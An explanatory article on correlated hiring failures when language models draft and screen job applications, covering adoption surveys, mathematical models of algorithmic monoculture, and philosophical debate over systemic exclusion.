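# Correlated failure in hiring when the same AI models write and screen applications

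## How language models came to write and screen job applications

Correlated failure in hiring occurs when many employers make the same mistakes about the same applicants. A good candidate whom one employer overlooks can normally try another, but if both employers use the same software, or software with the same blind spots, the second application may fail for the same reason as the first. The problem has taken a new form with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Applicants use them to draft résumés and cover letters, and employers use them to screen applications. Researchers now ask whether repeated errors cause some people to be rejected everywhere they apply, and whether applicants gain from using the right model even when they are no better suited to the job.

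Hiring is an example of a selection market, where many candidates apply to many selectors for a limited number of places. The writer model is the language model an applicant uses to draft or polish an application. The screener is the algorithm or language model an employer uses to score, rank or filter applications. No known study records both the writer model and the screener for the same real applications, so each finding describes either one side of the market or an experiment that simulates both.

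Before chatbots, employers filtered applications by fixed rules and keywords, and some then turned to machine learning. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications that passed between 2018 and 2022 through pymetrics, a vendor whose models scored people on how they played online games. Language models widened what software could assess. As Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) point out in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, a language model can draw inferences from a whole résumé, whereas a keyword system looks for set terms. According to *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation by the rights group Privacy International, at least one recruitment platform, Talenteria, advertises ChatGPT for initial candidate screening.

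### From draft to shortlist

Language models may help write both the job posting and the application. SHRM, the US association for human resources staff, lists writing job postings among the most common uses of AI in recruiting. A student applying for a graduate job in accounting can paste the posting and her CV into a chatbot and ask for a tailored letter. Some job sites supply the writer model themselves. Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work, introduced an "AI Bid Writer" in April 2023 that drafts a letter from the employer's job description. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) uses records from the site, which cover 5 million letters. Some applicants also use AI to send their applications. *36% of Job Seekers Use AI in Their Search* (2026) reports a vendor's poll of 500 US job seekers, in which 20% of those who used AI in their search let it submit applications automatically.

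The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers about what happens after someone applies. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. They apply a fixed rule to the answers, so the quality of the applicant's writing makes no difference. Software may then score and rank the CV and written answers, and may also score games, psychometric tests or interview transcripts. Applicants can use language models again at this stage. In a survey published in October by the UK's Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026), 92% of employers suspected or had confirmed misconduct by students during selection, most often unauthorised use of AI in interviews and online assessments.

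After screening, a recruiter may see only a shortlist. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. Its evidence came from volunteers, so it is a better guide to how such systems work than to how common they are. Because the software screens candidates early, an interviewer can still turn down a weak candidate it let through, but nobody later in the process meets a strong candidate it removed.

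### Scores, rankings and pairwise choices

A screener can sort applications in several ways, and the choice affects how much a small preference for one style of writing matters.

Scoring gives each application a number separately from the others. The pymetrics models produced a score between 0 and 1, and scores above 0.5 normally counted as "recommend". On average, 58.2% of applicants for a position passed. With a fixed cut-off like this, an applicant's result does not depend on who else applied, and a slight bonus for style changes the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off.

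Ranking puts applicants in order and takes as many from the top as there are interview slots, so one applicant can gain a slot only if another loses it. Researchers often convert scores to ranks because models use their scales differently. A seven from a strict screener may mean more than an eight from a lenient one. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine language models score applications from 1 to 10 and averaged four runs of each. They then compared the screeners by how each ranked eleven versions of the same candidate's letter.

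In pairwise choice, the screener sees two applications and picks one. Comparing every pair among 141 applicants, the average number per graduate role in the ISE survey, would take 9,870 choices, so the method suits experiments and short final lists better than a first sift. Xu and colleagues used it to test a screener on different versions of one résumé. When two versions differ only in style, even a very slight preference can decide the choice every time. A model that picks one style in 80% of pairs may still rate it only a fraction of a point higher on a ten-point scale.

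### How many applicants and employers use AI

The most useful US figure on employers comes from SHRM's December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources professionals. Of their organisations, 39% used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Recruiting here includes writing postings and scheduling interviews, so the share that screens with AI must be lower. The share of applications screened by AI may be higher than the share of employers that screen with it, because large organisations receive more applications and are more likely to use AI in human resources (60% of extra-large organisations did, against 33% of small ones).

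The best recent figure on applicants' use of AI covers students. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) surveyed more than 1,860 graduating US seniors in the spring and found that 46% had used AI in their job search (*Ready or Reluctant?*, 2026). A year earlier the figure was 33%, and about 65% of those users had AI help with a cover letter. If that 65% share still held in 2026, roughly 30% of seniors wrote cover letters with AI. Older job seekers may use AI at different rates.

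European figures are patchier. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, 20.0% of companies used AI for any purpose in 2025, so no more than that could have used it to hire. In a 2025 Ulster University survey, only 4% of employers had adopted AI in recruitment, while in an Irish early-careers survey summarised by Trinity College Dublin, 60% of employers were not using it. The British figures in ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) help to explain such gaps, because ISE separates AI from automation by preset rules. Employers had fully automated 57% of numerical reasoning tests, but AI-only systems ran just 15% of game-based assessments. The often-repeated claim that 90% of employers use hiring algorithms also mixes these categories, because it counts any ranking or filtering software, most of which doesn't use a language model.

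Polls by companies that sell job-search or recruiting products report much higher figures, and those figures differ widely. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a résumé-builder company, in which 79% said their companies used AI in hiring and 35% used it to screen or rank. In another poll of hiring managers, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026), 58% named screening. Among applicants, the Gdoc.io poll of 500 people puts AI use at 36%, Symplicity's *The AI-Assisted Applicant* (2026) puts it at 74% of students, and a survey in HRO Today puts it at 84% for editing résumés alone. Sampling error for 500 or 1,000 respondents is only three to four percentage points either way, so most of the variation must come from differences in who answered and what counted as "using AI". Gdoc.io also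 announced that AI users receive 40% more job offers "as a result", a causal claim that a poll of this kind cannot support. These polls are poor evidence of how common AI use is. The stronger surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of both employers and applicants uses AI, but none of them measures screening by language models separately.

The pressure on employers to automate screening is easier to document. Fortune (2025) reported that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026*, by Hogarth and McCartney (2026) for the British personnel institute CIPD, found that 58% of employers had seen more applications from unsuitable candidates and 33% had seen more from suitable ones.

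### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

Once models work on both sides, the word "correlation" can refer to three different things.

Employers' decisions may be correlated, meaning that they reject the same people. The suspected cause is usually called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of a single crop because the plants share the same weaknesses. A mixed planting would lose only part of its harvest. By analogy, polyculture describes employers whose algorithms differ and make largely independent errors. Employers that buy from the same vendor may still get different results for the same applicant. A pymetrics model always returned the same score for the same game data, but when Privacy International sent identical CVs to identical job listings on Talenteria,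 the scores varied enough to turn an interview into a rejection. Such randomness is also a fault, but it makes employers agree less often.

Applicants' texts may be becoming more alike. Daniel Chait, who heads the recruiting-software company Greenhouse, told Fortune that employers end up "not being able to tell anyone apart", and the Careers and Enterprise Company, an English careers body, describes hundreds of very similar "vanilla" applications. Both accounts are impressions, not measurements. This convergence could happen even if a person read every letter. It leaves the reader with less information but doesn't single out anyone for rejection.

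A screener may also give higher marks to text written by certain models. Several experiments have found self-preference, in which a model rates its own text above equivalent text from a person or another model. Several screeners may instead share a preference for the same models' writing, whether or not it is their own. The distinction affects how widely an applicant is excluded. If employers use many different screeners and each favours only its own writing, an applicant loses marks at most employers but gains them wherever the writer and screener are the same model. If the screeners share a preference, an applicant who used a disfavoured model loses marks everywhere, which makes employers' decisions more alike.

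### The independence baseline

Some people are rejected everywhere by chance, so a count of them means little without a comparison. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same 20 employers, and each employer interviews 250 of them, for a total of 5,000 interviews. If every employer picks independently and at random, each person's chance of getting no interviews is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, which is about three people. If all 20 employers use the same ranking, the same 250 people get every interview and the other 750, or 75%, get none.

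Systemic exclusion is the name for one applicant being screened out by every employer considered. The independence baseline is the rate of it that would arise if each employer decided independently at its usual rejection rate. Between the extremes, what counts is how many separate rankings the employers have among them:

| Independent rankings shared among the 20 employers | Applicants with no interview |
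|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 1 | 75% |

In this simple case, twenty employers who buy from four vendors therefore behave like four employers. Researchers have used formal models to study when sharing a screener also harms the employers.

The baseline rises with the rejection rate. If each employer interviewed only one applicant in a hundred, 82% of people would get no interview anywhere even if employers chose independently, compared with 99% if they all used the same ranking. A high rate of failure in a very selective market is therefore not evidence of monoculture. If employers reject applicants at different rates, the baseline is the product of those rates. The calculation also requires data on people who apply more than once, and the average applicant in the pymetrics records submitted 1.24 applications to positions using that vendor.

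### Shared merit and shared error

A rate above the baseline shows that employers agree, but they may agree because they are right. Suppose half the applicants to the 20 employers lack a qualification the job requires, and every employer notices this and interviews a random half of the rest. Each employer still interviews a quarter of the pool, but 50% of applicants get no interview anywhere, against a baseline of 0.3%. No employer has misjudged anyone's qualifications. The record of interviews and rejections would be the same if all the applicants were qualified and the screeners marked down half of them for using a particular writer model.

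Only the second case contains correlated errors, which means that different decision-makers make mistakes about the same applicants more often than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers can't tell the cases apart from the decisions alone. Later job performance would help, but employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. Bommasani and colleagues partly addressed this by running every pymetrics applicant through every model, which separates people who had only applied for unsuitable jobs from people whom most models would reject. They did not test whether the game scores predict job performance, so their data cannot show which rejections were mistakes.

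The nine screeners that Pagan and colleagues tested ranked candidates almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. That agreement could reflect merit or a shared error, since the researchers graded candidates' fit by how similar the text of the CV was to the job description. They then held the candidate and job fixed and compared how the screeners ranked eleven letters, each written by a different model. Agreement was 0.63 when the screeners saw only the letter and 0.27 when they also saw the CV. The applicant's merit cannot explain this agreement, because the applicant never changed. Some of the letters may have been better written, but models wrote all of them, so the difference is not evidence of the candidate's ability. Agreement fell when the CV was included because the CV then supplied most of what the screeners scored, and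 the choice of writer model had less influence.

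## Mathematical models of employers sharing one screening algorithm

The example of the 20 employers showed how a shared ranking concentrates interviews on the same people. In several mathematical models, employers are worse off sharing a screener, even when it is more accurate than anything one of them could build alone. Nearly all models of this kind cover only the screening half of the market, and their applicants have a fixed quality and do no writing.

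### Two firms and one better ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms agree on what makes a good candidate but cannot observe it directly. Each firm chooses between a private ranking from a human evaluator and a more accurate ranking from an algorithm vendor. Errors in the private rankings are independent, whereas firms that use the vendor receive the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

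Their theorem concerns the total quality of the two hires. Under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm does better to adopt, whatever the other firm does. Yet both would hire better people if neither adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver because each one has a reason to take it.

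### A worked example

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1. A ranking puts them in the true order with probability r and otherwise in a random order. The private rankings have r = 0.60 and the shared one has r = 0.63.

If both firms use the shared ranking, the first hire is worth 3 when the ranking is right and 2 on average when it is random, which gives an average of 0.63 × 3 + 0.37 × 2 = 2.63. The second firm hires the next person on the same list, who is worth 2 on average in either case. Together, the two hires are worth 4.63 on average.

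If both firms use private rankings, the first hire is worth 0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 = 2.60. The second firm now has a fresh list, and its hire takes three steps to work out:

1. The first firm takes the best candidate 73.3% of the time: the 60% of cases in which its list is right, plus a third of the other 40%.
2. If the second firm's list is right, it hires the best person left. That is the candidate worth 2 in 73.3% of cases and the candidate worth 3 in the rest, for an average of 2.267.
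3. If the second firm's list is random, it picks either of the two people left. The three candidates are worth 6 together and the first hire takes 2.60 of that, so the other two average 1.70.

The second hire is therefore worth 0.60 × 2.267 + 0.40 × 1.70 = 2.04, and the total is 4.64. Moving to the shared ranking raises the value of the first hire by 0.03 but lowers that of the second by 0.04.

However, neither firm considers the total when it chooses. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire when the firm is equally likely to hire first or second.

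| The firm's own choice | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Private ranking | 2.3200 | 2.3110 |
| Shared ranking | 2.3435 | 2.3150 |

A firm that adopts the shared ranking alone gets 2.63 when it hires first and 0.63 × 2.267 + 0.37 × 1.70 = 2.057 when it hires second, which averages 2.3435. A firm that refuses alone gets 2.60 when it hires first and 2.022 when it hires second, because its more accurate rival has taken the best candidate slightly more often. Each firm does better on average by adopting the shared ranking, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They end up with 2.3150 each, when they would have had 2.3200 each if both had refused. The highest total, 4.6545, comes when exactly one firm adopts, but the other firm then gains by adopting too.

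### Why the theorem holds

In this example, the paradox appears only when the shared ranking's accuracy is between 0.625 and 0.64. Below 0.625, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better with its private one, so only one firm adopts the shared ranking. Above 0.64, the extra accuracy outweighs the lost independence, and both firms gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a similar range exists in general under their two conditions.

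Kleinberg and Raghavan call one condition a preference for the first position. It requires that, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list be worth more on average than the second. The firm hiring second would then rather use a new, independent ranking than take the next candidate on the list its rival used. They give the example of a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its top choice, the committee would do better to meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to hire the runner-up. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, requires that the firm hiring second do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, since such a rival leaves better candidates behind.

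When the shared ranking is only as accurate as the private ones, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking prefers a private one, because a fresh list is better. When the shared ranking is nearly perfect, the firm prefers to share it. At some accuracy in between, 0.625 in the example, the firm does equally well either way, so two firms that share each do exactly as well as a firm that uses a private ranking while its rival uses the shared one. But that firm would do better if its rival also used a private ranking, which is less accurate. Both firms would therefore do better with private rankings than with the shared one. If the shared ranking is very slightly more accurate than that break-even level, each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, but both still do worse than they would with private rankings.

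### How large the loss can be

The loss in the example is small. Random hiring would give a total of 4. Private rankings add 0.64 to that, and sharing an algorithm reduces this gain by 0.01, or 1.6%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing reduces the gain over random hiring by about 4%. That gain is the whole total, because candidates there are worth zero on average. In a case with three firms and four candidates, sharing lowers the average value of each firm's hire from about 0.552 to 0.551.

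With some kinds of ranking error, sharing an algorithm causes no loss. In the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings, each place on the list goes to a weighted random draw from the candidates not yet placed. After one firm hires its top candidate, a second firm therefore does equally well, on average, with the next candidate on the same list or the top remaining candidate on an independent one. With 15 candidates and errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than a normal distribution, a firm can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

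The 2021 paper, which Jon Kleinberg co-wrote, left open how bad the outcome could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) supplied a limit. Its model allows any number of firms and any mixture of private and shared rankings. The best possible assignment of rankings to firms produces a result at most twice as good as the one that follows when each firm chooses a ranking for itself.

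The proof is based on the people whom firms would hire under the best assignment. When firms choose for themselves, rivals may take some of these people before the firm that would have hired them gets its turn. If the people taken make up at least half the best assignment's total value, the firms together have already hired that half. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available when the firms' turns come, and each firm could get at least its part of it by switching to the ranking it would use under the best assignment. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be getting more than half the value.

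The limit applies only if no candidate has negative value and a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. It weakens as rankings depart from the second condition, and it disappears if this bias is unbounded. A screener's preference for certain writer models could violate that condition, because the screener might then usually rank a weaker candidate with favoured text above a stronger one without it.

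The case against sharing also assumes that private rankings make independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider this implausible. (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 model.) Hiring managers share biases, such as a tendency to overrate attractive candidates, and different vendors train algorithms on overlapping data. The more the private rankings agree, the less the firms lose by sharing one.

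Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared screener can contain at least as much information as separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they gave firms a single shared estimate of each candidate, independent estimates, or the average of all the independent estimates. Firms that shared the average hired the best people. Firms with independent estimates did almost as well, and firms with the single estimate did worse. In these simulations, firms did worse because they had less information, and sharing a score did no harm when it combined everything they knew. Such a score may be hard to build in practice, since somebody has to pay for all the separate data and models.

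### Many firms with a common cutoff

With more firms, sharing one algorithm can do much more harm. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms, fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants who prefer some firms to others. Each applicant has a true value that is the same for every firm, but firms see only an estimate, the true value plus random noise. Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate, while under polyculture, each firm's estimate has its own independent noise.

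Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they already have. In their model, this means that all firms have the same cutoff and each makes an offer to every applicant whose estimate is above it. Applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level where accepted offers exactly fill the jobs.

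An applicant gets a job under monoculture if their only estimate is above the cutoff, and under polyculture if the highest of their many estimates is. Polyculture gives everyone many chances, so its cutoff has to be higher, or there would be more hires than jobs.

One market that Peng and Garg simulated can be worked out by hand. There are half as many jobs as applicants, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Under monoculture, the cutoff score is 0.5 and an applicant's chance of getting a job equals their true value, so someone with a true value of 0.6 gets a job 60% of the time and someone with 0.2 does 20% of the time. The average hire has a true value of 0.67, compared with 0.50 if firms hired at random.

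Under polyculture with 25 firms, the highest of an applicant's 25 noise values averages 0.46 and is usually close to that. Nearly everyone's highest estimate is therefore too high by about the same amount, so ranking applicants by their highest estimates comes close to ranking them by true value. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches hiring all applicants worth more than 0.5, and no others, which gives the highest possible average of 0.75. The market combines the firms' information even though no firm learns from the others, because if one firm underrates a strong applicant, another will almost certainly rate them highly. For the same reason, enough firms with poor independent screeners can together hire better people than they would with one good shared screener.

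### When independent errors make hiring random

This result depends on the kind of errors screeners make. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) extended the model to firms of different sizes and applicants with any preferences. (They describe colleges and students, but the structure is the same.) If noise is light-tailed, as it is when it follows a normal distribution or has a fixed maximum, very large errors are so rare that the highest noise value each applicant gets across many firms is nearly the same. With enough firms, only the best applicants then get jobs.

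If noise is long-tailed, the opposite happens. In a long-tailed distribution, the chance that an error above some level also exceeds that level by any fixed amount approaches 100% as the level rises. The Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes, is long-tailed. Firms' cutoffs then rise until only extreme overestimates clear them, so real differences in ability hardly affect who is hired. With enough firms, every applicant has the same chance of a job, whatever their true value. Exponential noise falls between the two cases, and in Peng and Garg's simulations adding more firms changed little.

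The benefit of many different screeners therefore depends on how often each one greatly overrates an applicant, which average accuracy doesn't measure. Both results also require a large number of firms, none with a disproportionate share of the jobs. They can hold within one group of firms that agree on what makes a good applicant, even if other firms have different standards.

### Who gains and who loses

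Peng and Garg predict that firms make worse hires under monoculture, provided that noise is light-tailed. But they also predict better matches, on average, for the applicants who get jobs. In their model, anyone who clears one firm's cutoff clears them all, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice.

For some applicants, independent screening raises the chance of getting a job but lowers the chance of getting their first choice. In the market worked out above, an applicant worth 0.6 has a 60% chance of a job under monoculture, and any job they get will be at their favourite firm. Under polyculture with very many independent screeners, they are almost certain to get a job but have only about a 10% chance of getting their first choice. An applicant worth 0.4 has a 40% chance of a job under monoculture and almost none under polyculture.

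In the matching model, firms that share an algorithm leave as many people without a job as firms that choose independently, because the number of jobs is the same. The 20 employers' shared ranking left far more people without an interview than independent choices did because each employer interviewed a fixed number of people and then stopped. Firms in the matching model move down the list until they have filled every job, so the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice still available at the next. Sharing then changes who goes without a job, and the people it adds to that group are disproportionately strong applicants whom the shared screener underrated. If firms instead apply a fixed pass mark, as employers using pymetrics normally did, sharing can still raise systemic exclusion.

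Peng and Garg also predict that monoculture reduces the advantage of applying widely. Under monoculture, every firm uses the same estimate of an applicant, so an applicant loses nothing by applying only to their favourite firm. Under polyculture, each application is another chance of a high estimate. People who apply to many more firms than others can then take jobs from stronger applicants who applied to few, and the firms lose part of the benefit of independent screening. Software that submits applications automatically could widen the differences in how many applications people send, though the model doesn't include it.

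The three predictions held in Peng and Garg's simulations when many applicants preferred the same firms. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the effects of shared screeners with real résumés. Real markets probably lie between full monoculture and full independence. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) models such cases and allows colleges to agree more about one group of candidates than about another. Candidates in the group they agree about less are more likely to get a place, even if each college's ranking is fair, because their chances vary more from one college to another. The proof covers two colleges, and simulations suggest the result extends to more.

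### Firms that chase the same people

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) drops the stable-matching assumption that firms can keep making offers until they fill their jobs. In its model, all firms see the same score for each applicant, which is the exact probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of the pool, and all firms choose whom to interview at the same time. Everyone who passes gets an offer, people with several offers accept one at random, and there is no second round. If every firm interviews the top scorers, many jobs stay empty even though the scores contain no errors.

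Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of the pool, applicants' scores are their chances of passing an interview and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone who passes one firm's interview would also pass the other's. If both firms interview the top 20%, 90% of those people pass, and 18% of the pool gets a job. If the firms divide the top 40% between them, 80% pass, and 32% of the pool gets a job. Neither firm would gain by switching to the other's candidates, because it would have at most a 50% chance of hiring each of them, while everyone it interviews alone has at least a 60% chance of passing.

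In a Nash equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own choice of whom to interview. A firm may interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth, but skip the second to avoid competition. When each firm can interview only a tiny share of the pool, the number of hires in equilibrium approaches N times the number when all N firms interview the same people. In Baek and colleagues' numerical tests, assigning every interview centrally could never raise the number of hires by more than 15% above the equilibrium.

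To reach this outcome, a firm has to know how many rivals are interviewing each applicant, which is hard to learn from its own records. Baek and colleagues found that a firm could need hundreds of observations just to tell which of two groups of applicants would yield more hires. They conclude that a platform supplying the shared scores must also tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant. Otherwise, firms will probably keep interviewing the top scorers, leaving both firms and applicants worse off.

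### Accuracy and being different

In these models, the best tool for a single user may not be the best once rivals have it too. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, found the same trade-off among people who use language models to produce content. These producers compete for an audience, and those who make the same thing share its value. The model isn't about hiring, but its producers are more like applicants than employers.

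In Raghavan's simplest example, two producers choose between an item worth 3 and an item worth 2. If both always make the better item, each gets 1.5. In equilibrium, each makes the better item 80% of the time and gets 1.8 on average. They would each get 1.9 if they made it 60% of the time, but then either could gain at the other's expense by making it more often. Competition pushes producers to differ, but less than would be best for them collectively. Raghavan proves that this holds generally in the model, and that more competitors lead to more variety.

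Raghavan then had small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when playing alone, against 68% for Phi 3.5. When several copies of the same model played and split the points for identical answers, Phi 3.5 did better. It could produce many different valid answers, whereas Llama 3.1's answers were more often wrong when they varied. A vendor's accuracy score may similarly mislead an employer. In the two-firm example, a private ranking with accuracy 0.60 is better than a shared one with accuracy 0.62 if the rival already uses the shared one.

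Raghavan expects competition to reduce sameness over time, but this requires users or their models to respond to the reward for being different. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer that give reason to doubt that models will. In their coordination games, people made more varied choices when the payoffs rewarded variety, but language models kept making similar ones. Hiring may also lack this reward, because an applicant gains nothing from an unusual letter if the screener rates the usual kind higher.

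### Applicants whose text comes from the screening model

None of these mathematical models includes an applicant who writes with the same AI model that screens the application. Kleinberg and Raghavan's candidates make no choices, and Peng and Garg's choose only where to apply. Errors in the estimates arise by chance, separately for each applicant. If screeners favour text from certain AI models, part of the error depends on which model the applicant used, and applicants who used the same model share that part. The nine screeners that Pagan and colleagues tested agreed to some extent on which models' letters were best, so different screeners may also share part of this error.

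Peng and Garg's model can show why that matters. In the market worked out above, suppose that half the applicants, regardless of ability, use a writer model that adds 0.2 to every firm's estimate. With very many otherwise independent screeners, applicants who use it get a job if they are worth more than 0.4, and the others need to be worth more than 0.6. Of two applicants worth 0.5, the one who uses the writer model is almost certain to get a job, and every firm rejects the other. Under monoculture, their chances would be 60% and 40%. With many screeners, the separate errors cancel out but the shared preference does not, so that preference decides between these two applicants.

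The result changes if each screener favours only its own model's writing. Under polyculture an applicant needs just one estimate above the cutoff, so all writer models that match the screeners at enough firms help applicants almost equally. Applicants who write without a model, or with one that few employers use for screening, are then at a disadvantage.

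## Whether being rejected everywhere by one algorithm is a distinct wrong

An applicant whom a shared screening model rejects everywhere may have a complaint, even if employers lose little by sharing the model. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this complaint differs from that of someone whom a single employer misjudged. Their arguments concern screening and do not consider which model an applicant used to write the application.

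### An arbitrary rule, used once or used everywhere

In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the best-known case that being rejected everywhere by one algorithm is a distinct wrong. They begin with a single employer that interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary in the sense that it does not help the employer find good staff. Creel and Hellman argue that the employer does not wrong the people it rejects, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. They make exceptions for an employer that acts on a bad reason, such as race, or breaks a promise about how it will choose.

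If many employers apply the same rule, however, people with the wrong shoelaces lose access to a whole area of working life. Creel and Hellman call a system with this reach an "algorithmic leviathan" and argue that exclusion on such a scale needs a justification. A rule that helps employers has some justification, though perhaps not enough if the harm is great, while an arbitrary rule has none. The exclusion is therefore wrong because of its scale, and arbitrariness matters only because it leaves the exclusion unjustified.

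Machine learning can produce such rules by accident. In one of their examples, the few graduates of a certain college in the training data all happen to have been bad employees, so the model learns to reject everyone who went there. Missing data can have a similar effect. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) point out in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that if a small group of qualified people is absent from data that several models share, all the models may reject them and still be very accurate overall. Suppose the group makes up 1% of applicants. A random sample of 100 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the sample would have to grow to about 460 to bring that chance below 1%.

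A screener's preference for certain writer models would also be arbitrary in this sense if it did not help employers find better staff. One employer with that preference would not wrong applicants, but many employers sharing it might. An applicant's complaint would be weaker than the college graduate's in one respect, because the applicant can switch writer models if they know which ones the screeners favour.

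### Who could reasonably object

Creel and Hellman list moral theories that would probably condemn exclusion from many opportunities, but they leave the full argument for another occasion. In the abstract for a USC talk, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel acknowledges that why and when such exclusion is unfair "has not yet been established". The abstract for another talk, part of MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), raises the question of whether the unfairness depends on a link with bias. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan summarise, Creel answers that discrimination does not account for all of the harm.

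The manuscript relies on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Creel argues that people whom a shared screener rejects everywhere could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce this exclusion without simply moving it to other people. As the alternative, Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness to its own screening. Exclusion here means never reaching a human reader, and an applicant has had a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a person will consider them.

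In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), including Creel, reach a similar view using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must get through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and few people can get around it. Fishkin discusses an imaginary society in which the only good life is a warrior's and every sixteen-year-old takes the same test to become one. Even if the test were accurate and all children had equal training, people with other talents would have no way to a good life. Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck calls for action even when there is a good reason for the rule behind it. In hiring, a bottleneck could form if every employer's software rejected people with gaps in their employment, and no single employer would see the overall effect.

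They also explore what would count as a remedy by imagining a society where a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and changes every year, so that a different 1% loses out. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion, yet nearly everybody keeps getting chances. Variety among vendors or criteria is therefore valuable only if it lets different people through. One shared algorithm with some randomness could spread chances more widely than twenty vendors whose models all reject the same applicants.

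### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm does not leave more people out of work. In their example, three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms, which hire one person each, in turn. The rankings are random.

If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job when ranked third, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If they use separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs. In 12 of these, Firm 1 ranks C first and hires C. In the other 24, Firm 1 hires someone else, and in half of those Firm 2 prefers the other remaining candidate to C. C therefore goes without a job in 12 of the 36 pairs, the same one-in-three chance as with a shared ranking.

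The equal chances depend on random rankings, but the total does not: as in Peng and Garg's matching model, the number of jobs settles how many people go without. When rankings contain information, sharing changes who those people are. The earlier example of candidates worth 3, 2 and 1 shows how, if every ranking has an accuracy of 0.60:

| Candidate's value | Left without a job, shared ranking | Left without a job, separate rankings |
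|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| 1 | 73.3% | 69.3% |

Sharing an algorithm more than doubles the best candidate's risk but nearly halves the second-best candidate's. Hedden and Raghavan accept that shared and separate algorithms will probably exclude different people. If exclusion means having no job, their reply is a serious problem for Creel's argument, because separate algorithms only move the exclusion to someone else, which Creel agrees is not enough.

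### Being considered by a person

Much therefore depends on Creel's decision to count human consideration instead of jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan think is a mistake. They argue that an applicant screened out by software still had a chance of getting a job beforehand, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They concede that getting through the screen can be worth something even without a job, because it may give an applicant confidence or interview practice, and that human consideration might be good in itself, which would be a reason to spread it more evenly. But they expect the benefit to be small in many cases, so they study a market in which algorithms rank everyone and make all the decisions. They reason that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

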